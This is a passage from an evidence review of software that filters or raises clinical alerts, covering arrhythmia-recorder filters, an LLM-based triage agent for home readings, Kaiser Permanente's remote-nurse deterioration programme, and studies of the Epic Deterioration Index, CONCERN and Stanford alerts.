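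The most detailed evidence on discarded arrhythmias concerns a different filter, SmartECG, from the German company Biotronik. Bisignani and colleagues, two of whom worked for Biotronik, ran it on 61,517 tracings from 368 patients, and it marked 42.8% as false. They then sampled 2,000 tracings in which the recorder had detected an arrhythmia. Physicians judged 708 of these detections correct, but SmartECG had marked 15 of them (2.1%) as false. After adjustment for how common each type of arrhythmia was, the estimated share was 2.6%. For AF it was 4.4%, but the first two physicians disagreed on 8.6% of the AF tracings, so some of the apparent errors may not be errors.

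The 15 tracings came from 15 patients. In 12 of them, SmartECG correctly recognised the same type of arrhythmia earlier or within three days, so the clinic would still have learned of the problem. Another patient had a slow heart rate that the filter rejected and a pause on the same day that it let through. For the remaining two, the filter recognised no further episode of that type before the study ended. The filter therefore missed fewer patients than tracings, but the patients it misses are those with infrequent episodes, and they are the people for whom doctors implant recorders.

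Tests of other filters give similar results. Crespin, Rosier and colleagues report in *Improved diagnostic performance of insertable cardiac monitors by an artificial intelligence-based algorithm* that a filter for the Implicity monitoring platform removed 76% of false detections, but also seven of 516 true ones (1.4%). An AI filter for an Abbott recorder removed no true detections, according to *Atrial fibrillation detection performance of an insertable cardiac monitor*, but only 39 of the patients in that test had confirmed AF.

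These tests suggest that such filters discard between 0% and about 4% of true episodes, depending on the product and the type of arrhythmia. This range is fairly reassuring, although companies supplied or helped produce much of the evidence. Nobody has shown that the share of true episodes lost at the Scottish clinics fell within it.

### An AI agent that triages home readings

Sentinel, an AI agent from the US company AnsibleHealth, checks the patient's record before rating how urgent a reading is, whereas a recorder filter classifies a single tracing. AnsibleHealth monitors people with chronic illnesses at home. In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) tested Sentinel on 500 readings that 340 of the company's patients had sent in during one day. The readings came from blood pressure cuffs, bathroom scales and pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen.

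Sentinel runs on Claude Opus 4.6, an LLM from Anthropic, and has 21 lookup tools. For every reading, it retrieved the patient's age and sex, diagnoses, medications, recent care and earlier readings. It then selected further lookups, and searched the clinical notes in 62% of cases. It then assigned one of four levels: emergency (contact the patient within an hour), urgent (within a day), monitor (review within two weeks) or not an issue.

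A patient's record can change the meaning of a reading. An 87-year-old woman's scale showed 72.05 kg, and most of the clinicians who graded the reading saw no issue. Sentinel rated it urgent because she had left hospital the day before and had gained more than 5 kg in about two days, a sign that she was retaining fluid. Two physicians who re-examined the case agreed that it needed attention.

Three physicians and three nurse practitioners provided the reference judgements. Three of the six graded each reading, and the majority vote counted as correct. All six co-wrote the paper and list AnsibleHealth as an affiliation. The researchers dropped 33 readings on which all three graders disagreed, leaving 467.

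Sentinel identified 23 of the 24 readings that the majority rated as emergencies (95.8%). It raised an alert, meaning a rating of urgent or emergency, for 92 of the 104 readings that the majority placed in those two groups (88.5%). Kim and colleagues compared these results with those of two simpler systems. One used fixed limits, and the other checked for readings outside the patient's own range over the previous 30 days.

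| System, 467 readings | Alerts | True alerts (of 104) | Missed | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | 250 | 102 | 2 | 148 | 41% |
| Sentinel | 144 | 92 | 12 | 52 | 64% |
| Patient's own range | 41 | 19 | 85 | 22 | 46% |

Sentinel would have cut alerts by 42% compared with fixed limits, and false alerts by almost two thirds. But it missed 12 readings that needed contact within a day, while the fixed limits missed two. Whether fewer alerts justify the ten additional misses depends on how ill those patients were and how many of the 250 alerts a busy team would have dealt with in time, and the study has no data on either.

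Staff would still have a heavy workload. Kim and colleagues calculate costs using an example of 1,000 readings a day. At the rates in their study, Sentinel would send staff about 330 alerts from those readings, including about 126 that called for contact within an hour.

Many of those would be over-triage, in which Sentinel rates a reading as more serious than the clinicians do. Sentinel over-triaged 105 of the 467 readings (22.5%) and rated 38 (8.1%) as less serious than the clinicians did. It labelled 56 readings as emergencies, and the majority of clinicians agreed on 23 of them.

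Kim and colleagues argue that much of this over-triage was justified. Two physicians re-graded the 17 readings that Sentinel had rated at least two levels above the majority. One thought the majority had been too lenient in 15 cases, and the other thought so in 16. After discussion, they agreed that none was plain over-triage. However, they could read Sentinel's full reasoning before they decided, which invites automation bias. No clinician re-graded the other 88 cases of over-triage or the 38 readings that Sentinel had rated lower than the majority, which matter most for a system that withholds alerts.

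The headline comparison with individual clinicians also needs care. The researchers compared each clinician with the two colleagues who had graded the same reading, leaving out readings on which those two disagreed. By this measure the clinicians recognised 60% of emergencies and Sentinel 97.5%. Both were judged the same way, but the percentages rest on 40 comparisons drawn from at most 24 different readings. Sentinel also used the emergency label more than twice as often as the majority did, and using the label more often raises the share of emergencies caught.

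The clinicians' task also differed from their normal work. They had a prepared summary and unlimited time, but each clinician's median time per reading was only 7 to 28 seconds. They might have looked longer with a real patient waiting. In their table, Kim and colleagues list one nurse practitioner at 95% and Sentinel at 91% for finding readings that needed contact within a day, although they write that Sentinel beat every clinician on this measure.

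The clinicians' disagreements make any exact figure doubtful. Two clinicians who graded the same reading chose the same level 60% of the time, and clinicians who saw a reading again repeated their earlier grade 76% of the time. Sentinel was more consistent, giving the same level in all five runs for 83 of 100 readings.

The researchers ran Sentinel on past data, so it withheld no alerts and the study measured no effect on patients. AnsibleHealth paid for the work, and its founder and chief executive is an author. In routine use, nobody would need to act on readings that Sentinel rates "not an issue". Sentinel gave 230 readings this rating in the study, and for 27 of them most clinicians had wanted at least a review within two weeks.

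### Veritas-RPM: a test without real emergencies

*Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) describes a system that would suppress false alerts from the home-monitoring platforms of Britain's National Health Service. Six specialised modules handle problems such as a loose sensor or low oxygen in a patient with chronic lung disease, and a final module resolves conflicts between them. The researchers tested the system only on simulated data. They generated 98 cases from known patterns of false alerts, and the system suppressed 82 of them (83.7%).

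All 98 cases were false alerts, so the test could not show whether the system would also suppress a true one. A program that suppressed every alert would have scored 100%. The system had a category for uncertain cases that needed human review, but its final module always forced a decision and never used that category. Misro and colleagues present the work as a feasibility test and plan a study with 200 real cases.

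### What a reviewer can correct after a filter

A physiologist in Scotland who reviews alerts after the filter can dismiss false ones, which can raise the PPV of the alerts clinicians finally act on, but cannot recover true alerts that the filter withheld. Suppose that a filter keeps 98% of true alerts and that the reviewer recognises 95% of the true alerts on the screen. Together they catch about 93%, and a perfect reviewer would raise this only to 98%. The same limit applies to a language model that screens sepsis alerts, if it can withhold them.

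Staff also see only one kind of error, the false alerts that the filter lets through, so a clinic may conclude that its filter is too lenient even while it is discarding real arrhythmias.

A second AI filter can discard true episodes that the first one kept. In *Performance of a cloud-based AI solution for reducing false positive alerts*, Varma, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) tested an AI filter that works on recorders from four manufacturers. Its sensitivity was 98.3% for recorders whose manufacturers already filter with AI, but that figure counts only the episodes that passed the first filter. If the first filter had kept 98.2% of true episodes, as Medtronic reports for AF, the two together would keep about 96.5%. Katapadi and colleagues warn that too many layers of filtering may reduce sensitivity.

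Rules that let certain alerts bypass the filter protect against the errors their designers foresaw. The Scottish clinics receive alerts for atrial fibrillation that lasts more than an hour, however the software classifies it, but the software can withhold an alert for a shorter episode without symptoms.

Software can also label alerts instead of hiding them. According to Katapadi and colleagues, SmartECG marks a tracing as probably false but leaves it where the clinician can open it and catch a mistake. Bisignani and colleagues estimated that SmartECG would cut review time from 83 to 48 minutes per patient per year, assuming reviewers ignore every tracing it marks as false. Reviewers who open all the marked tracings would save no time. A clinic could open them only for patients in whom a single episode would change the treatment.

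Random checks can also help, provided they cover the withheld alerts. Octagos Health, which screens recorder alerts for the US clinics in Katapadi and colleagues' study, has an independent heart-rhythm specialist review up to 15% of transmissions at random. But for recorders with AccuRhythm, Medtronic's filter has already removed the episodes it classified as false, so the specialist's sample does not include them.

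## Kaiser Permanente: nurses who review each alert before the ward hears of it

When a recorder filter withholds an alert in Scotland, no clinician sees it. Kaiser Permanente, a US health insurer with its own hospitals, instead has nurses check the alerts. Its Advance Alert Monitor programme uses software to estimate which ward patients at its 21 hospitals in Northern California are about to deteriorate, and nurses in a remote centre read each alert before anyone at the hospital hears of it. The programme is a large working example of prior review, and its evaluation included data on deaths.

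### From a risk score to the bedside

Escobar (2020) and five co-authors describe the programme in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*. It works as follows:

1. Every hour, the software calculates each ward patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 12 hours, meaning an unplanned transfer to intensive care or death on the ward. It uses vital signs, laboratory results, neurological checks, earlier diagnoses and the time already spent in hospital.
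2. If the risk reaches 8%, the software alerts the remote nurses, who work day and night.
3. A remote nurse reviews the patient's chart.
4. The remote nurse contacts the rapid response nurse at the hospital.
5. The rapid response nurse assesses the patient at the bedside and contacts the physician.
6. The physician decides what to do. The options include a rescue plan, which may mean moving the patient to intensive care, and an urgent consultation on palliative care, which focuses on comfort and the patient's own wishes.
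7. The remote nurse keeps following the chart and checks that hospital staff have completed the programme's steps.

The model is a logistic regression, a long-established statistical method that adds up weighted risk factors. Kaiser fitted it to 649,418 hospitalisations from 2010 to 2013. The patient deteriorated in about 3% of them.

A person, not an AI, summarizes the record. Kaiser Permanente's *Nursing Annual 2017 new knowledge innovations and improvements* (2018) describes the remote staff as critical care nurses with at least a master's degree, who phone the rapid response nurse with the alert and "any pertinent clinical information". Nurses, like LLMs, can omit or misstate something important, but Kaiser does not appear to have published an error rate for these calls.

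The alerts are not emergencies. According to *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a profile from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the rapid response nurse has three hours to assess the patient, consult the physician and document both. Nurses comply more than 90% of the time.

The 12-hour forecast also allows for late data. Escobar, Turk and colleagues (2016) found in *Piloting Electronic Medical Record–Based Early Detection of Inpatient Deterioration in Community Hospitals* that nurses usually entered vital signs 15 to 30 minutes after taking them, and occasionally two hours after. Computer delays sometimes added another hour or two.

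### Why ward staff no longer see the scores

Kaiser first tried the software in two hospitals, South San Francisco from November 2013 and Sacramento from April 2014. There was no remote nurse. The scores appeared in the patient's electronic record every six hours, and the rapid response team had to look for them.

Kaiser changed this when it extended the programme to its other hospitals. Paulson, Dummett and colleagues (2020) explain in *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* that Kaiser took the scores off frontline clinicians' screens and placed a remote nurse between the software and the rapid response team. Escobar and his co-authors say this was done to minimise alert fatigue.

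Kaiser hid the scores as a precaution against alert fatigue, although it had not measured the problem and the pilot had not shown that visible scores caused it. Escobar and colleagues lacked the resources to survey clinicians, but physicians and rapid response nurses spoke favourably of the system in repeated meetings. Dummett, Adams and colleagues (2016) write in *Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice* that nobody suggested switching it off.

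Paperwork was a clearer burden in the pilot. The physician's note began as a checklist covering every organ system, which annoyed physicians who already knew the patient. The team went through more than 30 versions before settling on a short note. Escobar and colleagues also note that once a score is in the chart, a clinician who doesn't address it may face a malpractice claim. Even a doubtful alert therefore needs a documented response.

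Hiding the scores also prevents ward physicians from using them to find and treat patients before an alert. In the pilot, some clinicians watched for patients whose scores were rising and treated them before they reached the threshold, which Dummett and colleagues call "chasing the alert". Rapid response nurses sorted their patients by score instead of searching through laboratory results and vital signs by hand, as they had before. No study has compared the benefit of such early action with the interruptions that visible scores cause.

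### About two alerts per hospital per day

At the 8% threshold, the model raises one new alert a day for every 35 patients. Paulson and colleagues put the total at about 16,000 alerts a year across the 21 hospitals, or roughly two per hospital per day. The remote team as a whole handles about 44 a day, slightly under two an hour. The monitors in the ICU where Ruppel and colleagues tested Alarm Advisor produced about six alarms per bed every hour, and the Advance Alert Monitor does not address alarms of that kind.

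The number of alerts is low mainly because of the threshold. Before the pilot, a working group at Kaiser weighed the model's sensitivity against the work that alerts would create, and clinicians agreed on a threshold of 8%. At this threshold the sensitivity is 49%, so the model misses about half of the patients who deteriorate. Dummett and colleagues reported a sensitivity of about 25% for the pilot. Hourly scoring may explain part of the difference, because it gives the software more chances to detect a patient's deterioration than scoring every six hours.

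The deaths in the 2020 evaluation are consistent with this. Judging by the percentages that Escobar's team report, about half of hospital deaths among ward patients occurred in stays without an alert. Some of those deaths were probably unavoidable. Ward staff can also call the rapid response team without an alert, and Dummett and colleagues stress that the pilot hospitals kept all their usual ways of calling for help.

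Most alerts concern patients who will not deteriorate in the next 12 hours. In the pilot, staff had to evaluate about 10 to 12 patients for each one who deteriorated (a positive predictive value of 8 to 10%). Staff in Barry and colleagues' study wanted at least 75%, but Kaiser's clinicians may have accepted a far lower figure because the alerts are few and allow hours for a response. Patients can also trigger repeated alerts, and the pilot's 3,881 alerts came from 1,413 patients, an average of nearly three each.

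### Do the remote nurses hold alerts back?

Published descriptions differ on whether the remote nurses pass on every alert. Escobar's team and Paulson and colleagues say the nurse reviews the chart and then contacts the hospital, and they don't suggest that the nurse filters out any alerts. But AHRQ says the nurse calls only if the chart confirms signs of possible deterioration. Kaiser Permanente's *Real-time in-hospital alerts associated with lower patient mortality* also describes nurses deciding whether a patient needs attention on site, and quotes Escobar as saying that this spares bedside staff unnecessary interruptions.

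Kaiser does not appear to have published how many alerts its remote nurses passed on or held back, so outsiders cannot calculate how many interruptions the nurses' review prevents. The reduction per hospital is small in any case, since holding back half of all alerts would spare each rapid response nurse about one call per day.

The remote nurse may also save time on the alerts that go through, because the rapid response nurse starts with the relevant facts, but no study has timed this. Some of the work has moved to the remote team from hospital staff, who used to check the scores every six hours.

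Escobar's team did not measure alarm burden on the wards. The comparison hospitals received no alerts from this software, so switching the programme on could only add to the number of alerts that hospital staff handled. Kaiser may have avoided the larger burden of showing hourly scores to everyone, but no hospital in the evaluation did that, so how much burden it avoided is unknown.

### Deaths after an alert

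The 19 hospitals outside the pilot started the programme one after another between August 2016 and January 2019. The researchers calculated risk scores from stored records for every hospital, including those that had not yet started, to find patients who would have triggered an alert if the programme had been running.

They compared 15,487 hospitalisations in which the patient reached the threshold at a hospital with the programme to 28,462 at hospitals without it. The comparison group included patients from the year before the first hospital started the programme. On average, the two groups were about equally ill on admission.

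The ratios in the table are adjusted for differences between patients and between hospitals, and for changes over time. A ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with the programme. For discharge, a ratio above 1 means patients left hospital sooner.

| Outcome | Alerted patients, with programme | Alerted patients, without | Adjusted ratio, alerted patients (95% CI) | Adjusted ratio, patients without an alert (95% CI) |
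|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 15.8% | 20.4% | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| Admission to intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% | 0.91 (0.84–0.98) | 0.94 (0.89–0.99) |
| Alive, at home or elsewhere outside hospital, and not readmitted at 30 days | 66.3% | 62.5% | 1.04 (1.02–1.06) | 1.00 (0.99–1.00) |
| Discharge (percentages replaced by average stay of survivors) | 6.5 days | 7.2 days | 1.07 (1.03–1.11) | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) |

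After adjustment, patients who reached the threshold were 16% less likely to die within 30 days if their hospital had the programme. The unadjusted reduction was 23%, so part of it came from differences between patients and hospitals and from the general trend. Kaiser's 2017 nursing annual reported more favourable early results, with 46% lower odds of death in hospital and 32% lower odds within 30 days.

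Patients entered the programme group because their score reached the threshold, whether or not the remote nurse called the hospital. If a nurse wrongly held back an alert and the patient died, the programme group's results still included the death. The Scottish recorder study could not detect this kind of error.

Counting deaths for 30 days also matters because the programme encourages palliative care. Hospital deaths could fall because more dying patients go home or to a hospice, even if nobody lives longer. Deaths in hospital fell from 14.4% to 9.8%. The difference between hospital deaths and all deaths within 30 days was about six percentage points in both groups, so there is no sign that the fall came only from patients dying elsewhere.

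The way deaths were counted may make the programme look slightly more effective than it was. The longest follow-up was 3.6 years, the length of the study itself, which suggests that the researchers stopped counting deaths when the study ended in February 2019. They treated missing outcomes as favourable, so patients who had an alert in the final month and died within 30 days, but after the study ended, may count as survivors. All 19 hospitals had the programme by then, so any such errors would favour it. The final month probably contributed only about 1,000 of the programme's 15,487 hospitalisations.

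### The estimate of 500 lives a year

Escobar's team estimate that the programme lowered the 30-day death rate of alerted patients by 3.8 percentage points, or about one death avoided for every 26 alerted hospitalisations. This equals 3.0 deaths avoided per 1,000 ward patients, which they convert to 520 per year (confidence interval 209 to 831).

The total of 520 seems somewhat too high. Three deaths per 1,000 would be about 460 a year for the reported 153,000 or so annual hospitalisations, and reaching 520 would take about 173,000. The calculation probably included patients admitted directly to intensive care, who were not part of the ward population.

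The annual figure is also a projection for a programme running in every hospital, but most hospitals had it for only part of the study. Applying the 3.8 points to the 15,487 hospitalisations in the programme group gives about 590 deaths avoided over the two-and-a-half-year rollout.

### Patients who never triggered an alert

A rapid response nurse who spends time on alerted patients has less time for others. Staff may also assume a patient is safe when no call comes, although the model misses half of those who deteriorate. To check for such harm, Escobar's team examined 504,889 ward hospitalisations in which the patient never reached the alert threshold.

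These patients were no more likely to die with the programme than without it. The confidence interval allows for a relative increase of at most 2%. About 4.2% of these patients died within 30 days of admission, so a 2% increase would be a little under one extra death per 1,000 patients. The researchers did not fix a margin in advance, so this is not formal evidence of non-inferiority, but an increase above 2% is unlikely.

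Patients without an alert left hospital very slightly later. The researchers looked only at broad outcomes such as deaths, intensive care and length of stay, and say they lacked the resources to search more fully for harm. A delay in pain relief or a missed fall would not show up in these figures.

Deaths hardly fell among patients without alerts. If care had improved for everybody, they should have fallen in this group as well, so the result favours an explanation specific to patients at high risk. The results for intensive care are less clear. Admissions fell by 9% among patients with alerts and by 6% among those without, so most of the fall may have had little to do with the alerts.

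### Other explanations for the fall in deaths

The three hospitals with the highest expected numbers of deaths and other outcomes started first, in random order. Managers scheduled the other 16 by geography and practical needs rather than at random, because only a few teams were available to set up the programme.

The analysis accounted for lasting differences between hospitals, so a hospital with an unusually low death rate could not make the program look falsely beneficial. The greater risk is that a hospital joined just as its managers were improving care in other ways. Choosing the start dates at random would have made such a coincidence less likely to affect the overall result.

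In all 19 hospitals, the raw death rate among patients who reached the threshold was lower after the programme started than before. The effect was therefore not confined to a few sites, although a general decline in deaths would produce the same pattern. Hospitals that joined late contributed little data from after their start, and the first four supplied 60% of the programme group.

In addition to the software and a remote nurse, each hospital in the programme had a rapid response nurse on duty at all hours, with no regular patients to look after. AHRQ puts the requirement at 4.2 full-time posts per hospital, which is the number needed to fill one position around the clock with 40-hour weeks. At about 760 alerts per hospital per year, this comes to more than 11 hours of nursing time per alert.

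Most of those hours probably go to other work. In the pilot, rapid response nurses also attended resuscitations and suspected strokes, checked on patients who had just left intensive care and helped colleagues with difficult procedures. Dummett and colleagues write that the plan for the remaining hospitals included a budget request for properly staffed teams, so some hospitals probably gained nurses along with the alerts. An experienced nurse with time to visit the sickest patients might prevent deaths without a risk score. That nurse would mostly visit the kind of patient who triggers alerts, so the lack of benefit among other patients does not rule out this possibility.

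With the programme, patients were also less likely to die without a palliative care referral. This could explain some of the fall in intensive care admissions, because some patients who discuss their wishes decide against intensive treatment. It less obviously explains the fall in deaths within 30 days.

Escobar's team looked for changes in care that might explain the result but found no clinically significant differences in vital sign measurements, treatments or patients' instructions about resuscitation. They could not identify exactly what clinicians did after an alert, or when, so they may have missed the actions that mattered. They accept that a broader change in the hospitals' culture could have caused the improvement.

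The programme also changed during the study. According to Kaiser Permanente's *Advance Alert Monitor Operations*, the rollout plan included moving from six-hourly to hourly alerts and recalibrating the model twice. Escobar's team describe repeated improvements to computing, documentation and working practices. The 16% reduction is an average over these versions.

The study cannot separate the remote nurse's effect from that of the rest of the programme. No hospital in the main analysis had the same software and rapid response nurse but no remote reviewer. The researchers excluded the two pilot hospitals, which came closest to this arrangement, because they had followed a different protocol. A further analysis that included them gave similar results, but it did not compare hidden scores with visible ones. In a smaller randomised trial that Escobar's team cite, alerts sent without a remote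 reviewer shortened hospital stays but did not reduce deaths. The two studies differ in too many other ways for the difference in their results to show that the reviewer saves lives.

Other hospitals may also find the arrangement hard to copy. Kaiser spreads the cost of its remote nurses over 21 hospitals, which Escobar's team acknowledge many hospitals could not do. Kaiser's patients are mostly insured members whose earlier records it holds, and they may be sicker on admission than patients elsewhere because Kaiser has been admitting fewer people.

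### The programme since 2020

Nurses have publicly questioned the programme. In April 2024, nurses from across California rallied at a Kaiser site in San Francisco over the use of AI in health care, KQED reported. Kaiser replied that AI "does not replace human assessment" and said the Advance Alert Monitor saved about 500 lives a year. *California nurses protest 'untested' AI as it proliferates in health care* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024) lists several complaints, including that the monitor can send mistaken alerts or miss deteriorating patients.

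Both complaints are consistent with the evaluation. A system with an 8% threshold and 49% sensitivity will send many alerts for patients who stay stable and miss many patients who deteriorate. The evaluation suggests that patients did better overall despite these errors, but it included no survey of the nurses who answer the alerts.

Kaiser continues to track how well staff follow the procedure. Intensive care nurses in Antioch ranked first in the regional programme for six years in a row, and Kaiser Permanente's *A model of excellence* (2025) praises them for consistently following the programme's workflow and meeting its goals. The report does not give death rates or say how many alerts proved useful.

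There appears to be no new study of patient outcomes from between 2021 and 2026. Kaiser Permanente (2026) still credits the programme with saving about 500 lives a year, close to the 2020 estimate. That estimate uses data up to February 2019, before the Covid-19 pandemic. Patients, staffing and treatment may have changed since then, so a newer evaluation would be needed to show whether the benefit has lasted.

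## Deterioration alerts sent without prior review

At Kaiser Permanente, remote nurses review each alert before ward staff learn of it. Other US hospitals send alerts straight to the rapid response team or to the patient's own nurse and physician. If patients at those hospitals do as well as Kaiser Permanente's, the remote nurses' review may be unnecessary.

### The Epic Deterioration Index

Two of the programmes use the Epic Deterioration Index, a score built into the hospital record software of the US company Epic. Every 15 minutes, it calculates a number from 0 to 100 using 31 items from a patient's record, including vital signs, laboratory results and nursing assessments. Like Kaiser's model, it is a form of logistic regression. It predicts whether the patient will need the rapid response team, move to intensive care, have a cardiopulmonary arrest or die in hospital.

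Hundreds of hospitals have adopted the index since Epic released it in 2017, according to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, but the best threshold for acting on it remains unclear. Stanford Hospital in California chose a score of 65 after testing the index on 6,232 of its patients. For predictions made 6 to 18 hours ahead at that threshold, about four in five alerts were false (a PPV of about 20%), and the index missed about four in five of the patients who deteriorated (a sensitivity of about 20%). RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, chose a lower threshold of 60.

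Other scores have done better than Epic's index. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores on 362,926 hospital encounters. The PPV of NEWS, a simple score that staff can work out by hand, was at least a fifth higher than Epic's, and a machine learning model called eCART did better still. At the high-risk threshold, the median warning was one hour for Epic's index, eight hours for NEWS and 11 hours for eCART.

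### RWJBarnabas: alerts to the rapid response team's phones

RWJBarnabas set up a committee in February 2023 to test the index at its main teaching hospital. Becker's Hospital Review reported in 2024 that the committee first corrected the index for oversensitivity. The hospital started a pilot in May 2023, three other hospitals followed later that year, and the whole health system went live in March 2024.

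When a patient's score passes 60, the software texts the alert and its main reason to the rapid response team. The committee chose to alert the team rather than the bedside nurse or attending physician to limit administrative work and avoid delays. Kaiser also wanted to spare ward staff, but at RWJBarnabas the first person to read an alert can walk to the bedside.

The software also withholds alerts from the team if the patient is already receiving intensive care or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert within the past six hours (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*).

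These rules do part of a human reviewer's job by removing alerts that would probably give the team no new information. But they depend on somebody already dealing with the patient. If staff dismiss a sepsis alert as false and the patient then gets worse for another reason, the team might get no alerts from the software for up to six hours. RWJBarnabas's public account of the study does not include the number of alerts the rules blocked.

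### Fewer deaths, more team calls

RWJBarnabas Health (2026) announced the results in July 2026, and the study appeared in *NEJM AI*. The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) describes these as two large academic centres, six community teaching hospitals and three non-teaching hospitals. The share of high-risk patients who died in hospital fell from 23.1% before the programme to 18.6% afterwards. After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower.

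Odds are the number of patients who die divided by the number who survive. When deaths are common, the odds fall by a larger percentage than the risk does. An 18% reduction in the odds lowers a death rate of 23.1% to about 19.8%. That is a 14% fall in risk, or roughly one death avoided for every 30 high-risk patients. The unadjusted odds fell by 24%, so differences between the patients before and after explain part of the raw improvement.

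Other changes may explain more of it, since RWJBarnabas was completing its move to Epic's record system in the same period. In its announcement, RWJBarnabas reported no comparison hospitals like Kaiser's.

The death rate among "high-risk" patients is also hard to interpret because the index used to classify them depends on what staff enter in the record. If training led nurses to measure vital signs more often, they would record more brief, mild disturbances, and more patients might cross the threshold of 60. The death rate in this group would then fall even if no lives had been saved. Deaths among all inpatients are a better measure in this respect. In 2024 the hospital system estimated that these had fallen by 15%, or about 100 deaths, but it had not yet tested whether the fall was statistically significant.

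The announced figures also cover only deaths in hospital, whereas Kaiser's researchers counted all deaths within 30 days.

Rapid response teams were called during 25.3% of high-risk patients' stays before the programme and 37.5% afterwards. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. RWJBarnabas does not report how many alerts were sent or how many hours staff spent on them, so the total staff time required is unknown.

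Even with the programme running, 62.5% of high-risk stays had no team call. The rules against repeat alerts and alerts for patients receiving comfort care probably explain some of these. In others, the team may have read the message, checked the record and decided against a visit, a judgement much like the one Kaiser's remote nurses make.

If the additional calls alone caused the improvement, the teams would have prevented about one death for every four additional calls, which would be an extraordinarily large effect for a bedside visit. More likely, the teams also saw some patients earlier than they otherwise would have, or something else lowered the death rate.

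The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the electronic record and messages to the team. Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, attributed the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm". Perry quotes the paper's call for research into which features of a rapid response team help to rescue patients. The study could not answer this because it evaluated all the measures together.

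### CONCERN: a score based on nurses' charting

The CONCERN trial is less open to such doubts because hospital units were randomly assigned to receive the software or not. The software's score is also unusual because it is based on nurses' behaviour. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check on the patient more often and write more in the record, sometimes before the vital signs change.

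Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021) described the design in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, before the trial had finished. The model's inputs, drawn from the previous 12 hours of the record, are how often nurses recorded vital signs and added comments, whether they gave as-needed medicines or withheld scheduled ones, how often they wrote notes, and what the notes said. The developers chose logistic regression partly because clinicians wanted to understand the results. On past data, the model detected deterioration 42 hours earlier than the Modified Early Warning Score, which relies on the measured values themselves.

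Staff saw a coloured icon beside each name in their patient list. Red meant active signs of deterioration, yellow meant increased risk, green meant low risk, and grey marked patients with less than 12 hours of data. Double-clicking the icon showed the reasons for the score and its course over 72 hours. To limit alert fatigue, the developers set the thresholds so that 2 to 3% of patients would be red and 20 to 25% yellow. A 30-bed ward would then have, on average, fewer than one red patient and six to eight yellow ones. Nurses and physicians had about 30 minutes of training. Staff on the comparison units saw no scores.

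The trial ran for a year in 74 units of two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports in-hospital death rates of 0.55% in units with CONCERN and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death per 250 patients. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that patients in the CONCERN units had a more than 35% lower risk of death, a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis, and an average stay over half a day shorter. They were also about 25% more likely to be transferred to intensive care.

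Deaths fell while transfers to intensive care rose, so it is more plausible that sick patients got there in time for treatment to help than that staff moved patients who did not need it. The extra transfers still added to the workload of intensive care staff. Liu, who reviewed the trial for the medical digest JournalFeed, advises hospitals to expand their intensive care capacity before introducing such a system.

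The shorter stays have the opposite effect. When planning the trial, Rossetti and colleagues expected an average stay of about six days, so cutting half a day would free roughly 8% of bed-days. Columbia's announcement does not include the time staff spent looking at the icons or responding to them.

A fall in deaths of more than a third is a very large effect for a coloured icon, and a second trial in other hospitals would make it more convincing. The score could also work differently elsewhere because it depends on charting habits. If a ward were so short-staffed that worried nurses had no time to write extra notes, a deteriorating patient's icon might stay green. The icon may also affect the score, since a nurse who sees yellow may check the patient more often and so push the score higher.

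Nobody checks the CONCERN score before it appears, but the score draws on the decisions of nurses who have already seen the patient. The trial therefore provides little evidence about unreviewed alerts from models that use only laboratory results and vital signs.

### Stanford: a meeting between nurse and physician

In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) studied Stanford's alert programme in four general medical units between January 2021 and November 2022. When a patient's score reached 65, the nurse and physician treating them each received an alert with instructions to hold a short structured meeting, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps. The hospital did not prescribe a particular treatment.

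Gallo and colleagues had no randomised comparison group, so they used a method called regression discontinuity, which compares patients on either side of the alert threshold. A patient whose score peaks at 64 is about as ill as one whose score peaks at 66, but only the second patient's team receives an alert. The researchers took each patient's highest score before any emergency and fitted one line to the outcomes of patients below 65 and another to those above. The gap between the two lines at 65 is the estimated effect of the alert.

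Of the study's 9,938 patients, 963 had a highest score within seven points of the threshold. The main result, about ten fewer escalations per 100 patients, comes from these 963 patients. An escalation was a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiopulmonary arrest.

| Outcome at the threshold | Change, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any escalation | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
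| Any escalation or death in hospital | −7.0 | −16.6 to 2.6 |
| Transfer to intensive care | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
| Rapid response call or arrest | −4.1 | −11.3 to 3.1 |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |

Only the first result is statistically significant, and only narrowly. When the researchers included patients whose scores were more than nine points from the threshold, that result's confidence interval also included zero. Their other checks support the finding. Patients' age and existing illnesses did not change abruptly at a score of 65, and neither did escalations among patients whose scores Stanford calculated but did not show to clinicians.

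The study does not establish that patients were as safe as before, because the interval for deaths includes increases of up to 5.6 percentage points. Its results also apply only to patients close to the threshold. Clinicians may recognise much sicker patients without an alert.

Stanford counted a call to the rapid response team as a bad outcome, while the RWJBarnabas programme was meant to work partly by increasing such calls. A meeting between nurse and physician may prevent an emergency or may only replace the call, and the escalation rate would fall either way. A drop in transfers to intensive care would be harder to attribute to meetings replacing calls, but transfers did not fall significantly when analysed on their own.

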